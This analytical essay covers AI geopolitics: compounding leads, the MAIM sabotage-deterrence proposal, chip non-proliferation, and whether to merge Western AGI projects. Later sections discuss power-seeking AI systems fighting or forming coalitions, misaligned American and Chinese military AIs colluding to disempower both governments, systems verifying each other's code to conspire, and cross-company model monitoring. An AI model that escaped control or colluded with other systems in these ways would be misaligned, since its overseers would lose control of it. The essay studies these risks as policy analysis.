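Most technological leads have eroded because followers can copy what the leader had to invent. Britain industrialised first, but by about 1900 the United States and Germany had overtaken it in heavy industry. AI companies lose secrets when researchers change jobs, competitors study their products or spies break in. Yet a temporary lead can have lasting effects. By the time Britain lost its industrial lead, European states had taken control of most of Africa and much of Asia, and many of those empires lasted into the 1960s.

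In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, commenters disagree about whether rivals could keep up by copying the leader's technology. One side argues that stopping technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort, such as an American-led bloc might make against authoritarian countries. The other replies that spying and leaks happen at human speed, so if one country advances a hundred times faster than normal, a stolen design that takes its rival a year to put to use would by then be a century of normal progress behind.

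That reply is more convincing for stolen designs than for stolen models. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the AI researcher itself and can put it to work immediately. Both sides then have the same software and differ in how many copies they can run. China has about a seventh of America's AI computing power, so a stolen model would help a rival American company more than a Chinese one.

Chips and energy also slow the leader. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to hit limits on power within a decade, and a new power station or high-tech factory typically takes one to three years to build. An American company cannot add computing capacity without Taiwanese chips and the Dutch machines used to make them. If AI improved itself through better software alone, it would avoid these delays at first. But AIs doing research would need chips to run experiments as well as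 to think, and human researchers often wait days for a result. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a huge AI workforce would design far better experiments and replace many of them with simulations. If they are wrong, the company with the best software gains much less from its lead, and the advantage goes to whoever can build data centres fastest.

Rivals could also use force to stop one country from outgrowing them. Forethought deliberately leaves out this possibility, which is a large gap in any forecast that a lead would be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse do consider it. A state that sees its rival about to pull away has a reason to attack while it still can, much as some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Nuclear weapons let a lagging power resist for some time, because even an economy a hundred times larger is vulnerable to missiles until it has a working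 defence. The leader therefore could not simply dictate terms, but the years just before such a defence was ready would be extremely dangerous.

Governments could deliberately help followers catch up. In an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project predicted that the race to superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, they propose delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies reach the frontier. People who believe in runaway leads can therefore favor broad access to frontier AI over restricting it to a few states, provided that everyone slows down first.

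### What would tell the two views apart

Both sides expect AI to improve quickly, so rapid progress alone is not evidence for either. The table lists observations that would count.

| What to watch | If leads compound | If rivals catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from AI-led research with a fixed number of chips | Each doubling of effort at least doubles performance | Gains shrink with each generation |
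| Distance between leading developers | Grows in capability, even if it stays the same in months | Stays small, or the leader keeps changing |
| Models that companies use but do not sell | Pull further ahead of public ones | Reach the market within months |
| Robots and factories | Output doubles in shorter and shorter times | Construction and power supply set the pace |

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes this and advises readers to ignore what AI companies say about risk, because the companies kept releasing stronger models after calling for a slower pace. That is a fair complaint about their conduct, but one would also expect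 a run of stronger models if Amodei were right. AI has started to improve AI. It is still unclear whether each round of improvement yields more than the last, because companies have been adding chips at the same time.

There is no public sign yet that one developer is pulling far ahead of the others. Amodei described the acceleration as industry-wide, and if all the leading companies speed up together, their ranking may not change. Open-weight models still trail closed ones by only about three months.

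However, measuring a lead in months can be misleading, because the gap in ability can grow while the gap in time stays the same. In the worked example, the follower was always the same time behind and still fell twelve-fold short. If progress has doubled in speed, three months now bring as much progress as six did before. A compounding lead would also appear first in unreleased models, which the count of months leaves out. An outside government could miss it for months unless it had the right to test the models companies use internally.

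## Superintelligence Strategy: two powers deterring each other and excluding the rest

A government that sees a rival about to take a permanent lead in AI has a reason to sabotage the rival's project first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, three American technologists proposed using that incentive to create stability: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want the great powers to deter each other by threatening sabotage, and to work together to keep dangerous AI from everyone they consider irresponsible.

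### How the three parts fit together

The first part is deterrence between great powers, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power warns the others that it will disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. The second part, non-proliferation, deals with "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, which threats may not deter. The third part, competitiveness, covers the rivalry that remains, in which states build chip factories at home, make drones and attract foreign researchers.

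Deterrence depends on non-proliferation, because threats of sabotage work best among a few governments that can talk to each other and weigh consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and owners would report every resale. Inspectors and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that chips stayed in their authorised locations, and a chip taken to an unauthorised country could shut itself down.

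Superintelligence Strategy would have companies guard model weights well enough to stop terrorists, but deliberately not well enough to stop the American or Chinese intelligence services. Hendrycks and colleagues think stronger security would take years, drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies and alarm Beijing. It would also make it harder for either power to catch up by theft. One defender of the strategy, replying to critics, counted stealing weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

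The strategy is meant as a middle course between giving everyone the weights of models that could help make weapons and starting an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first. The weights of those models would belong to a "multipolar regime with responsible states". Hendrycks and colleagues don't list these states, but only the United States and China now have both frontier AI and the means to sabotage each other on a large scale.

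### Why a government might hold back

The deterrence argument has four steps: a rival sees a threatening project, the rival is able to disrupt it, the developer believes the rival is willing to, and so the developer doesn't attempt it.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year. A rival has reason to fear such a project because the developer might succeed and dominate everyone else, or might lose control of what it had made.

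A government that wanted to stop such a project could start small and go further if the developer ignored it.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their staff |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often, stealing weights |
| Open sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
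| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to build large data centres far from cities and to agree not to harden them against attack. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, the scheme relies on prevention instead of retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can therefore deter a developer even if the developer would never find out who was responsible. That answers one objection in Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which lists the difficulty of tracing attacks among seven differences from nuclear deterrence, but their other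 objections are harder to answer.

### Where the deterrent could fail

Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better algorithm. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold recalls that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had improved their methods instead of buying more hardware. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or mistakenly attack a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service.

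Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, but needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it see one. For now, states can detect violations by spying, because security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. Spying will become less reliable as the companies improve their security.

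A rival also needs enough time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. If it took only weeks, a government could still be debating the evidence when the project finished. They answer that states could then agree on earlier warning signs, but the earlier the sign, the more often ordinary AI work would also trigger it.

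Even timely sabotage might only delay the project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to the last good copy of its model. In exercises MIRI describes, where players acted as governments, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja would still call that useful. A developer that spends money on protecting its data centres has less for research and shows its rivals that it won't negotiate.

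Escalation is probably the most serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work, and that no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But this example also counts against them, because if fear of American retaliation keeps rivals from attacking the grid, it could also keep them from attacking the power plants that supply American data centres.

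Finally, the two sides have to agree on what counts as a threat. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI may take over research one task at a time, and no single task would seem worth a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja think precise limits are unnecessary because governments can explain their concerns as they go along, and early, mild sabotage would also convey them. That might work between governments that talk often. Otherwise, the victim could easily mistake sabotage meant as a warning for the start of a larger attack.

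These doubts compound. If a developer thinks that detection, enough time, successful disruption and the will to attack are each 80% likely, it would expect sabotage only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). That could deter a cautious government, but not one that believes its survival depends on winning.

The most recent assessment is also sceptical. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A visible intelligence explosion might persuade them to risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If so, the deterrent would reach full strength only when little time remained to negotiate and a mistake would be most dangerous.

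### Whether the race is worth winning

A few months before the MAIM proposal, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a race makes war between great powers more likely, raises the risk of losing control of the AI and undermines liberal democracy. Katzke later contributed to the draft of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the two papers share much of their reasoning.

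Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. The table gives made-up values of the four outcomes for the United States, and China's values mirror them.

| | China holds back | China races |
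|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the United States thinks China is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Deterrence can lower that threshold. If the prospect of sabotage cut the value of racing alone from 3 to 1, any chance of Chinese restraint above 25% would be enough. But this only works if mutual restraint, valued here at 4, is worth more than racing alone. A president who was confident of controlling superintelligence might value racing alone at 5, and would then race whatever China was expected to do.

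Rendall and colleagues give three reasons why such confidence would be misplaced, the "triple risk" of their title. The United States could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or AI could escape everyone's control. They also doubt that China is racing, at least judging by its public behaviour, and blame American technology companies for much of the talk of a race. Washington has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the United States were in a race for survival. If they are right, the main danger is that the United States, fearing a Chinese project, will prompt China to start one.

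Rendall and colleagues would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. They think joint safety research might work even if other agreements fail. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it put on its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. No country gains from another losing control of its AI, so a state could publish what it learned even without a treaty. Publishing would also help countries outside the club, and it would not depend on excluding them.

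### Toner's case against long-term non-proliferation

Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists is the strategy's least controversial aim, but it may be the hardest to sustain. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that the cost of any particular AI capability falls quickly after a developer first achieves it. She distinguishes limiting who can work at the frontier from limiting access to a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Export controls can help limit who works at the frontier, because training there may need hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can do little to contain a fixed ability once a gaming computer is enough for it.

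Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months. At that rate, a dangerous ability that cost $100 million to train at first would cost about $550,000 after five years and $3,000 after ten, even if chips never became cheaper.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium was a physical bottleneck. A regime that began by tracking a few hundred data centres could therefore end up policing most of the world's computers, and the states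 running it would gain power as it grew.

The usual reply is that a delay gives defenders time. Toner agrees, and calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Water companies could use it to secure their systems, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, monitor outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. She supports modest measures to lengthen it, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, but she criticizes the hope that a capability's spread can be prevented indefinitely.

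Toner attributes that hope to Hendrycks and colleagues, which seems a little unfair. In the version of their paper dated 14 April 2025, nine days after her essay, they write that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution" and buys time to make society more resilient. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since they devote many pages to controlling chips and weights and only a few lines to using the time gained.

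The length of that delay matters a great deal. The best open-weight models now trail closed ones by about three months, which is long enough to fix a web browser but far too short to replace a water company's control systems. If a club also kept its best models from foreign defenders, as the June 2026 order did, the delay would mainly help its own members.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

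The two powers would have to cooperate to keep chips and weights from others. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if Washington guards its chips like fissile material, Beijing will do the same out of self-interest. They cite the American programme that helped secure nuclear material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. But Russia was short of money and needed the help, whereas China is a strong competitor whose companies gain customers by publishing their weights.

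President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September 2026. They agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The two governments also promised to speed up work on communications for military crises (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

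The Trump-Xi summit produced no binding AI agreement. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". Xi called for AI to stay under human control and sounded more cautious than Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

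The two governments have taken a small step towards managing their rivalry. The incident channel could make deterrence safer, because one government could use it to ask the other whether an accident at a data centre was really an attack. But the announcements contained nothing about restricting other countries, and there is little sign that the two governments are about to form a cartel.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *How powerful AIs get cheap* hopes the United States and China will agree that only they may develop dangerous AGI, but thinks this is unlikely for now.

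### Two rivals and everyone else

Hostile powers have made such bargains before. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, while they backed opposite sides in Vietnam, and signed it on 1 July 1968. Nuclear deterrence protected the two countries from each other, but it did not protect Czechoslovakia. Soviet-led troops invaded it seven weeks after the signing, and the United States did not intervene.

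MAIM has the same gap. Each superpower threatens sabotage to stop the other from dominating it. If the United States used its lead in AI to dictate trade terms to Canada, or China did so to Vietnam, the balance between the two powers would hardly change, and the other superpower would have little reason to risk a war by interfering. A smaller country that started its own frontier project would be in a worse position, because either superpower could disable the project and the country could probably do little in return.

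Two powers that controlled nearly all frontier AI could collude without a secret pact. Each could offer harsh terms, knowing that customers had nowhere else to go, and together they could shut down newcomers in the name of non-proliferation. They could enforce this with the chip controls that "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes, under which chips stop working unless they regularly receive a fresh authorisation. The paper compares this to disabling a stolen iPhone. The supplier could use the same feature to switch off a country's data centres, including those running open-weight models that the country had stored as a fallback.

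The strategy's hopeful ending raises the same problem. Once tensions have eased, Hendrycks and colleagues foresee a slow, "multilaterally supervised" intelligence recursion that leads to superintelligence, with "negotiated benefit-sharing". They don't say who would negotiate. If the United States and China did so alone, they could together gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

Superintelligence Strategy does not call for any of this, and most countries would still be better off with two suppliers than with one, because rivals compete for friends. India got help from both sides during the Cold War, and today China's open-weight models give other countries an alternative to American ones. Collusion is also hard to maintain, because each side can win customers by secretly breaking the agreement. But this protection depends on continued rivalry, which the strategy aims to reduce.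 Better relations between Washington and Beijing would lower the risk of war between them but also weaken every other country's bargaining position.

### What would protect third states

The label "rogue" needs a definition that the two powers can't change to suit themselves. A fair rule would be based on conduct, such as supplying terrorists or refusing to secure data centres, and would let an excluded country appeal to a body that neither superpower controlled. It would also let countries in once they met the conditions, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear states only those that tested a weapon before 1967.

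Countries other than the two powers also have a strong claim to see what inspectors find. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it began an intelligence recursion, since they would suffer too if it lost control of it. Including inspectors from these other countries would make it harder for the two powers to hide a joint project or falsely accuse a smaller country.

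A few changes could make chip controls much less threatening. A chip that reports its location helps catch smugglers without giving anyone the power to turn it off. If expiring authorisations were necessary, several governments could share the power to renew them. Restrictions on a particular capability could also lapse after a fixed period unless members voted to renew them. Toner's argument supports this, because there is no reason to make a restriction permanent if it can only buy time. While a restriction is in force, other countries' defenders should get the same patches, vaccines and defensive models as the club's own.

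To share power within a country, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving every citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could use the portion or rent it out, so people would keep some leverage after AI takes over their jobs. The paper proposes nothing comparable for foreign states. Guaranteeing each of them a share of compute on its own soil would apply the same idea abroad.

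These promises would be worth little if third states could not enforce them. Their best leverage is in the chip supply chain, where the United States still needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. The competitiveness part of the strategy would weaken that leverage by moving chip production to America. Washington has a good reason to do this, since a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off its supply, but every new American factory makes the United States less dependent on its partners. Those partners should ask for guarantees before they lose their leverage.

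## One Western AGI project or several: rivals as a check

Even if the United States and China deterred each other, each would still have to decide how many AGI projects to run at home. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which quotes that recommendation, considers an extreme version in which the US government merges all development into one project under its direct control. It warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. People might accept the concentration of power in exchange for greater safety if one project would be safer, but if rivals make AI safer, a merger would reduce both safety and freedom.

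Some of the current debate is about who should own the AI companies, which is a separate question from how many there should be. A government could own several companies and let them compete, and private owners could merge theirs. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that the public can't leave it to oligarchs. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) replies that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI to companies that are open to investors worldwide and subject to government rules, and his model works with one leading company or several.

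### Racing, theft and power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how a merger would affect racing, model theft and power concentration. Western companies would no longer race each other, but Forethought expects the gain to be modest. Teams inside one project could still compete, and regulators could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research and sell visibly safer products.

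Merging the Western projects could help or hurt the West in its race with China. Pooling Western chips would speed up development, and a longer lead would let the United States pause at the most dangerous point, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might pool its own chips in response, try harder to steal the model, or even blockade Taiwan. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically hard to stop once it was ahead.

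A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies would attack it earlier and harder. Some weak points depend on the number of employees and buildings, which a merger does not reduce. Forethought concludes that a merger would do more to keep models from criminals and smaller states than from China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have a stronger motive after a merger.

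Forethought is most confident that a merger would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing, such as an AI system that secretly served one person. Without competition forcing the project to sell its best systems, everyone else would get weaker ones. The project would also be closer to the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The government could write rules to limit these risks, for instance by letting other companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by barring the project from lobbying and from investing in the media. But competition is a more reliable check, because companies with rivals have to sell good products to survive, while a government can drop its own rules.

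Forethought's best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad", though its researchers stress how unsure they are. This view depends partly on their estimate that misalignment has less than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, which they admit is lower than many others'. Someone who put the chance at 50% might accept much more concentration of power, but only if a merger made misalignment less likely. Forethought doubts it would, because of how China would probably respond.

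Rising costs favour fewer AGI projects but could still leave room for more than one. This weakens a common argument for planning a merger now, which is that one will happen anyway. If training AGI cost $100 billion and the market for it were worth $350 billion, three companies could split the market equally and each still make a profit. Forethought also thinks governments could stop one company from pulling away. They could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. Selling weights would preserve competition, but it would also give thieves more places to steal powerful models from.

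### Belfield's case for an allied project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan would help pay for a pilot cluster in the United States. If it worked, larger ones would follow every year or two. Governments would not ban private frontier training, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, while companies got the previous generation. Belfield grants that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

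He ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven properties.

| What the project should be | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Hard to steal from | National | Allied | Private |
| Careful to test AI before using it | Allied | National | Private |
| Unlikely to fuel a race | Allied | Private | National |
| Unlikely to provoke a conflict | Allied | Private | National |
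| Hard for those in charge to abuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Likely to happen at all | Private | National | Allied |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgements. Adding them up gives the allied project a total of 10 and the other two 16 each, where lower is better. This sum is crude because it gives feasibility no more weight than any other property. A bigger problem is that Belfield compares the allied project only with a single corporate project and a single national one, and leaves out Forethought's preferred arrangement of several companies under good regulation.

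The best argument for including allies is that they would scrutinize the project. The Manhattan Project was secret from Congress and even the vice president, and nobody debated in public whether to use the bomb. Allied governments and investors would want evidence before funding a partnership, so its managers would have to produce that evidence and discuss it. China would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president would struggle to plan one secretly with a dozen partners involved. Belfield accepts that the partnership would be more bureaucratic than the market, might stifle different approaches and would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

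The allies' power to restrain Washington looks weak, however. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions, while allies would have a right to be consulted and to leave. The clusters would be on American soil under American guard, so if Britain left in protest, the US would keep the trained model. The Dutch and the Taiwanese would have more leverage, because the project would need their machines and chips to train its next model, but it could keep running the current one without them. They would therefore have the least leverage once the project had a system powerful enough to abuse.

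In his plan, Belfield also assumes that costs will soon exclude nearly everyone else. He expected a frontier cluster to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030, so that very few people could decide to build one, whatever governments did. That may still happen, but in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all competing at the frontier.

### What rivals can do

Rivals are well placed to find each other's mistakes. Amazon reported the jailbreak of Fable 5, for instance, and Anthropic checked the finding against other models. The companies had commercial motives, but outsiders learned more from both than they would have from either alone. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that invites applications for the Foresight Institute's grants for decentralised technology, argues that a single organisation would put less effort into attacking its own models than a whole industry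 does, and that its AI could therefore deceive it more easily.

The essay adds that a single project is a single point of failure, because one accident or theft would affect everything. Ruthless people would also compete to run such a powerful organisation, and whoever won could impose one set of values on everybody. Several projects would make this less likely, but four American companies probably differ less from one another than any of them does from a village council in Kenya. The argument about values therefore supports involving many countries more than it supports involving many companies.

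Rivals might also be able to resist an aggressor. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AI systems that seek power for themselves. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people could form a coalition with them, much as small states gain influence through alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore tentatively prefer many systems to one. They concede that a long war between such systems could kill human bystanders, and that frequent wars could make a single system the better choice.

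Their model of such a conflict has three main quantities: the time the leading AI needs to prepare an attack, the time its follower needs to prepare a defence, and how far the follower lags behind. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, a rival project is ready in time only if it is less than 20 days behind the leader. The leading American companies have been within a few months of each other, which might not be close enough. Attackers may have a further advantage, because they need only one flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find nearly every flaw.

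Extra rivals make an attack less attractive. If each rival independently has an even chance of being ready, an attacker facing one rival wins half the time, but an attacker facing three wins only 12.5% of the time. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has even more reason to focus on defence. But every additional power-seeking system is also another possible attacker.

### How competition can go wrong

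Companies that act cautiously fall behind their competitors, even if the managers of every company would prefer to wait. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* calls this a multipolar trap, in which everyone follows their own interest and ends up worse off. The essay also accepts that having many developers would spread dangerous capabilities and make attempts to seize control a constant threat.

Keeping the companies close in capability makes this worse, as Cotra warned. A follower has to be close behind the leader to defend itself in time, but a small lead gives the leader less time to check its own work.

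Rivals may also protect each other. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also competes with it, so it has reasons to report Anthropic's faults and reasons to keep quiet about them. If a safety scandal would bring stricter rules for the whole industry, every company has a reason to stay silent about the others' faults. Scrutiny by competitors is therefore useful alongside independent inspectors but a poor substitute for them.

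### Four projects with a hidden flaw

How much rivals help against misalignment depends on whether their systems fail for the same reasons. As an invented example, suppose each project has a 10% chance of producing an AI with a dangerous flaw that no test reveals.

| | One project | Four projects, unrelated flaws | Four projects, half the risk shared | Four projects, all the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
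| Every system is flawed | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 10% |
| At least one system is flawed | 10% | 34% | 23% | 10% |

If the flaws are unrelated, there is a 0.01% chance (0.1⁴) that all four systems are flawed and a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one is. In the half-shared case, there is a 5% chance of a flaw common to all four, and each project also has a separate chance of about 5.3%, so its total chance of a flaw is still 10%.

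If sound systems can always contain a flawed one, a catastrophe happens only if every system is flawed, and four projects with unrelated flaws are a thousand times safer than one. If a single flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe, as in the opening section's example with *n* developers, four projects are more than three times as dangerous as one. Four projects are as safe as one if sound systems contain a flawed one about 71% of the time.

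If four projects share half their risk of a flaw, most of the benefit of having several projects is lost, while most of the harm remains. The chance that every system is flawed rises from 0.01% to 5%, but the chance that at least one is flawed falls only from 34% to 23%. If all the flaws are shared, four projects carry the same risk as one.

Rival developers are likely to share some flaws, because they use similar methods, train on much of the same text and hire each other's staff. A company that trains its model on a competitor's answers may also copy some of the competitor's flaws. The number of AI systems can also overstate how many are independent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a future in which AGI is an economy of specialised agents rather than one system, because most businesses prefer a cheap model that is good enough. Thousands of such agents would fail together if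 their makers had adapted them from the same two or three models.

Cotra expects countries to depend on AI for protection against AI, as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. She worries that if similar training has left both the American and the Chinese military AI systems badly misaligned, the systems might cooperate to disempower both governments. They could do so without sharing a goal, if each had more to gain from escaping human control than from fighting the other.

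To conspire, two misaligned systems would have to trust each other, and either might do better by revealing the plot to its owners. But AI systems may be better than people at making credible promises. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code to check what the other will do. The essay presents this as a way for people's AI assistants to make deals that people could not make on their own, but misaligned systems could use the same ability to conspire.

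Governments could improve the odds of containment by making the systems more different from one another and limiting the damage each could do. They could have one company's model monitor another's that was trained with different methods, and give neither more access than it needs. The seL4 operating-system kernel similarly lets each component reach only the parts of the computer it has permission to use, so an intruder who breaks into one component does not get the rest. Autonomous systems built on seL4 withstood attackers in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency. But a merged project could use this kind of isolation too.

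### Restraint that does not depend on rivalry

Republican security theory, which the political scientist Daniel Deudney has reconstructed from older writers on republics, treats war between states and despotism at home as parts of the same problem. People are exposed to war under anarchy, where no authority stands above the rivals, and to despotism under hierarchy, where everyone obeys one authority. Deudney's alternative to both is "negarchy", an order in which the parties restrain one another.

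Deudney's historical example in *The Philadelphian system* (1995) is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The federal government had no monopoly on legitimate force, since the states had their own militias, but the states were not independent enough to behave like separate countries. James Madison and the constitution's other defenders wanted a union strong enough to prevent wars between the states without creating a new despot.

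By this standard, four AI companies racing without common rules resemble anarchy, and one government project resembles hierarchy. A negarchy would have several developers, each with some power to inspect the others and to stop a dangerous step. Forethought suggests two designs that come close. In one, several projects compete but need a central body's approval before they train a much more capable model. In the other, a single project does only the basic training and safety testing, and must share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. Both designs divide power despite having different numbers of projects, which supports Forethought's view that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. Belfield's partnership would come closer to a negarchy if allies could block a training run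 rather than only leave.

The American union, however, lasted 74 years and ended in civil war. Until then its division of power had protected slavery in the southern states, so preserving different values is not always a gain. Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* that modern technology has made mutual restraint necessary worldwide, through a form of world government whose members check one another. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing the book, objects that Deudney does not explain how to get there without violence or a rigid hierarchy. The same gap exists for AI, because the developers and governments now in the lead would have to accept the restraints first.

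### Several companies under one government

Having several AI companies provides little protection against a government that can give them all the same order. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every AI contract with his department include "any lawful use" terms, according to Lawfare. If every supplier had agreed, the Pentagon could have used all their models on the same terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon turned to others. Because Anthropic's refusal did not bind other companies, six senators wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and three more to ask about the department's access to their technology and their controls against misuse, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

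Having separate companies still made some difference. Anthropic could refuse in public and sue, which a government department could hardly have done. Its lawsuit exposed a contradiction in the government's case. The *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026) points out that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act on Anthropic, which would have implied that the company was essential to national security, a few days before he treated it as a threat. The Pentagon also kept negotiating with the company right afterwards, so other suppliers were apparently not perfect substitutes. But the check was slow and incomplete. A week after Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, a Pentagon official said the company was still a "supply chain risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)), and a separate designation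 under another law was in fact still in force.

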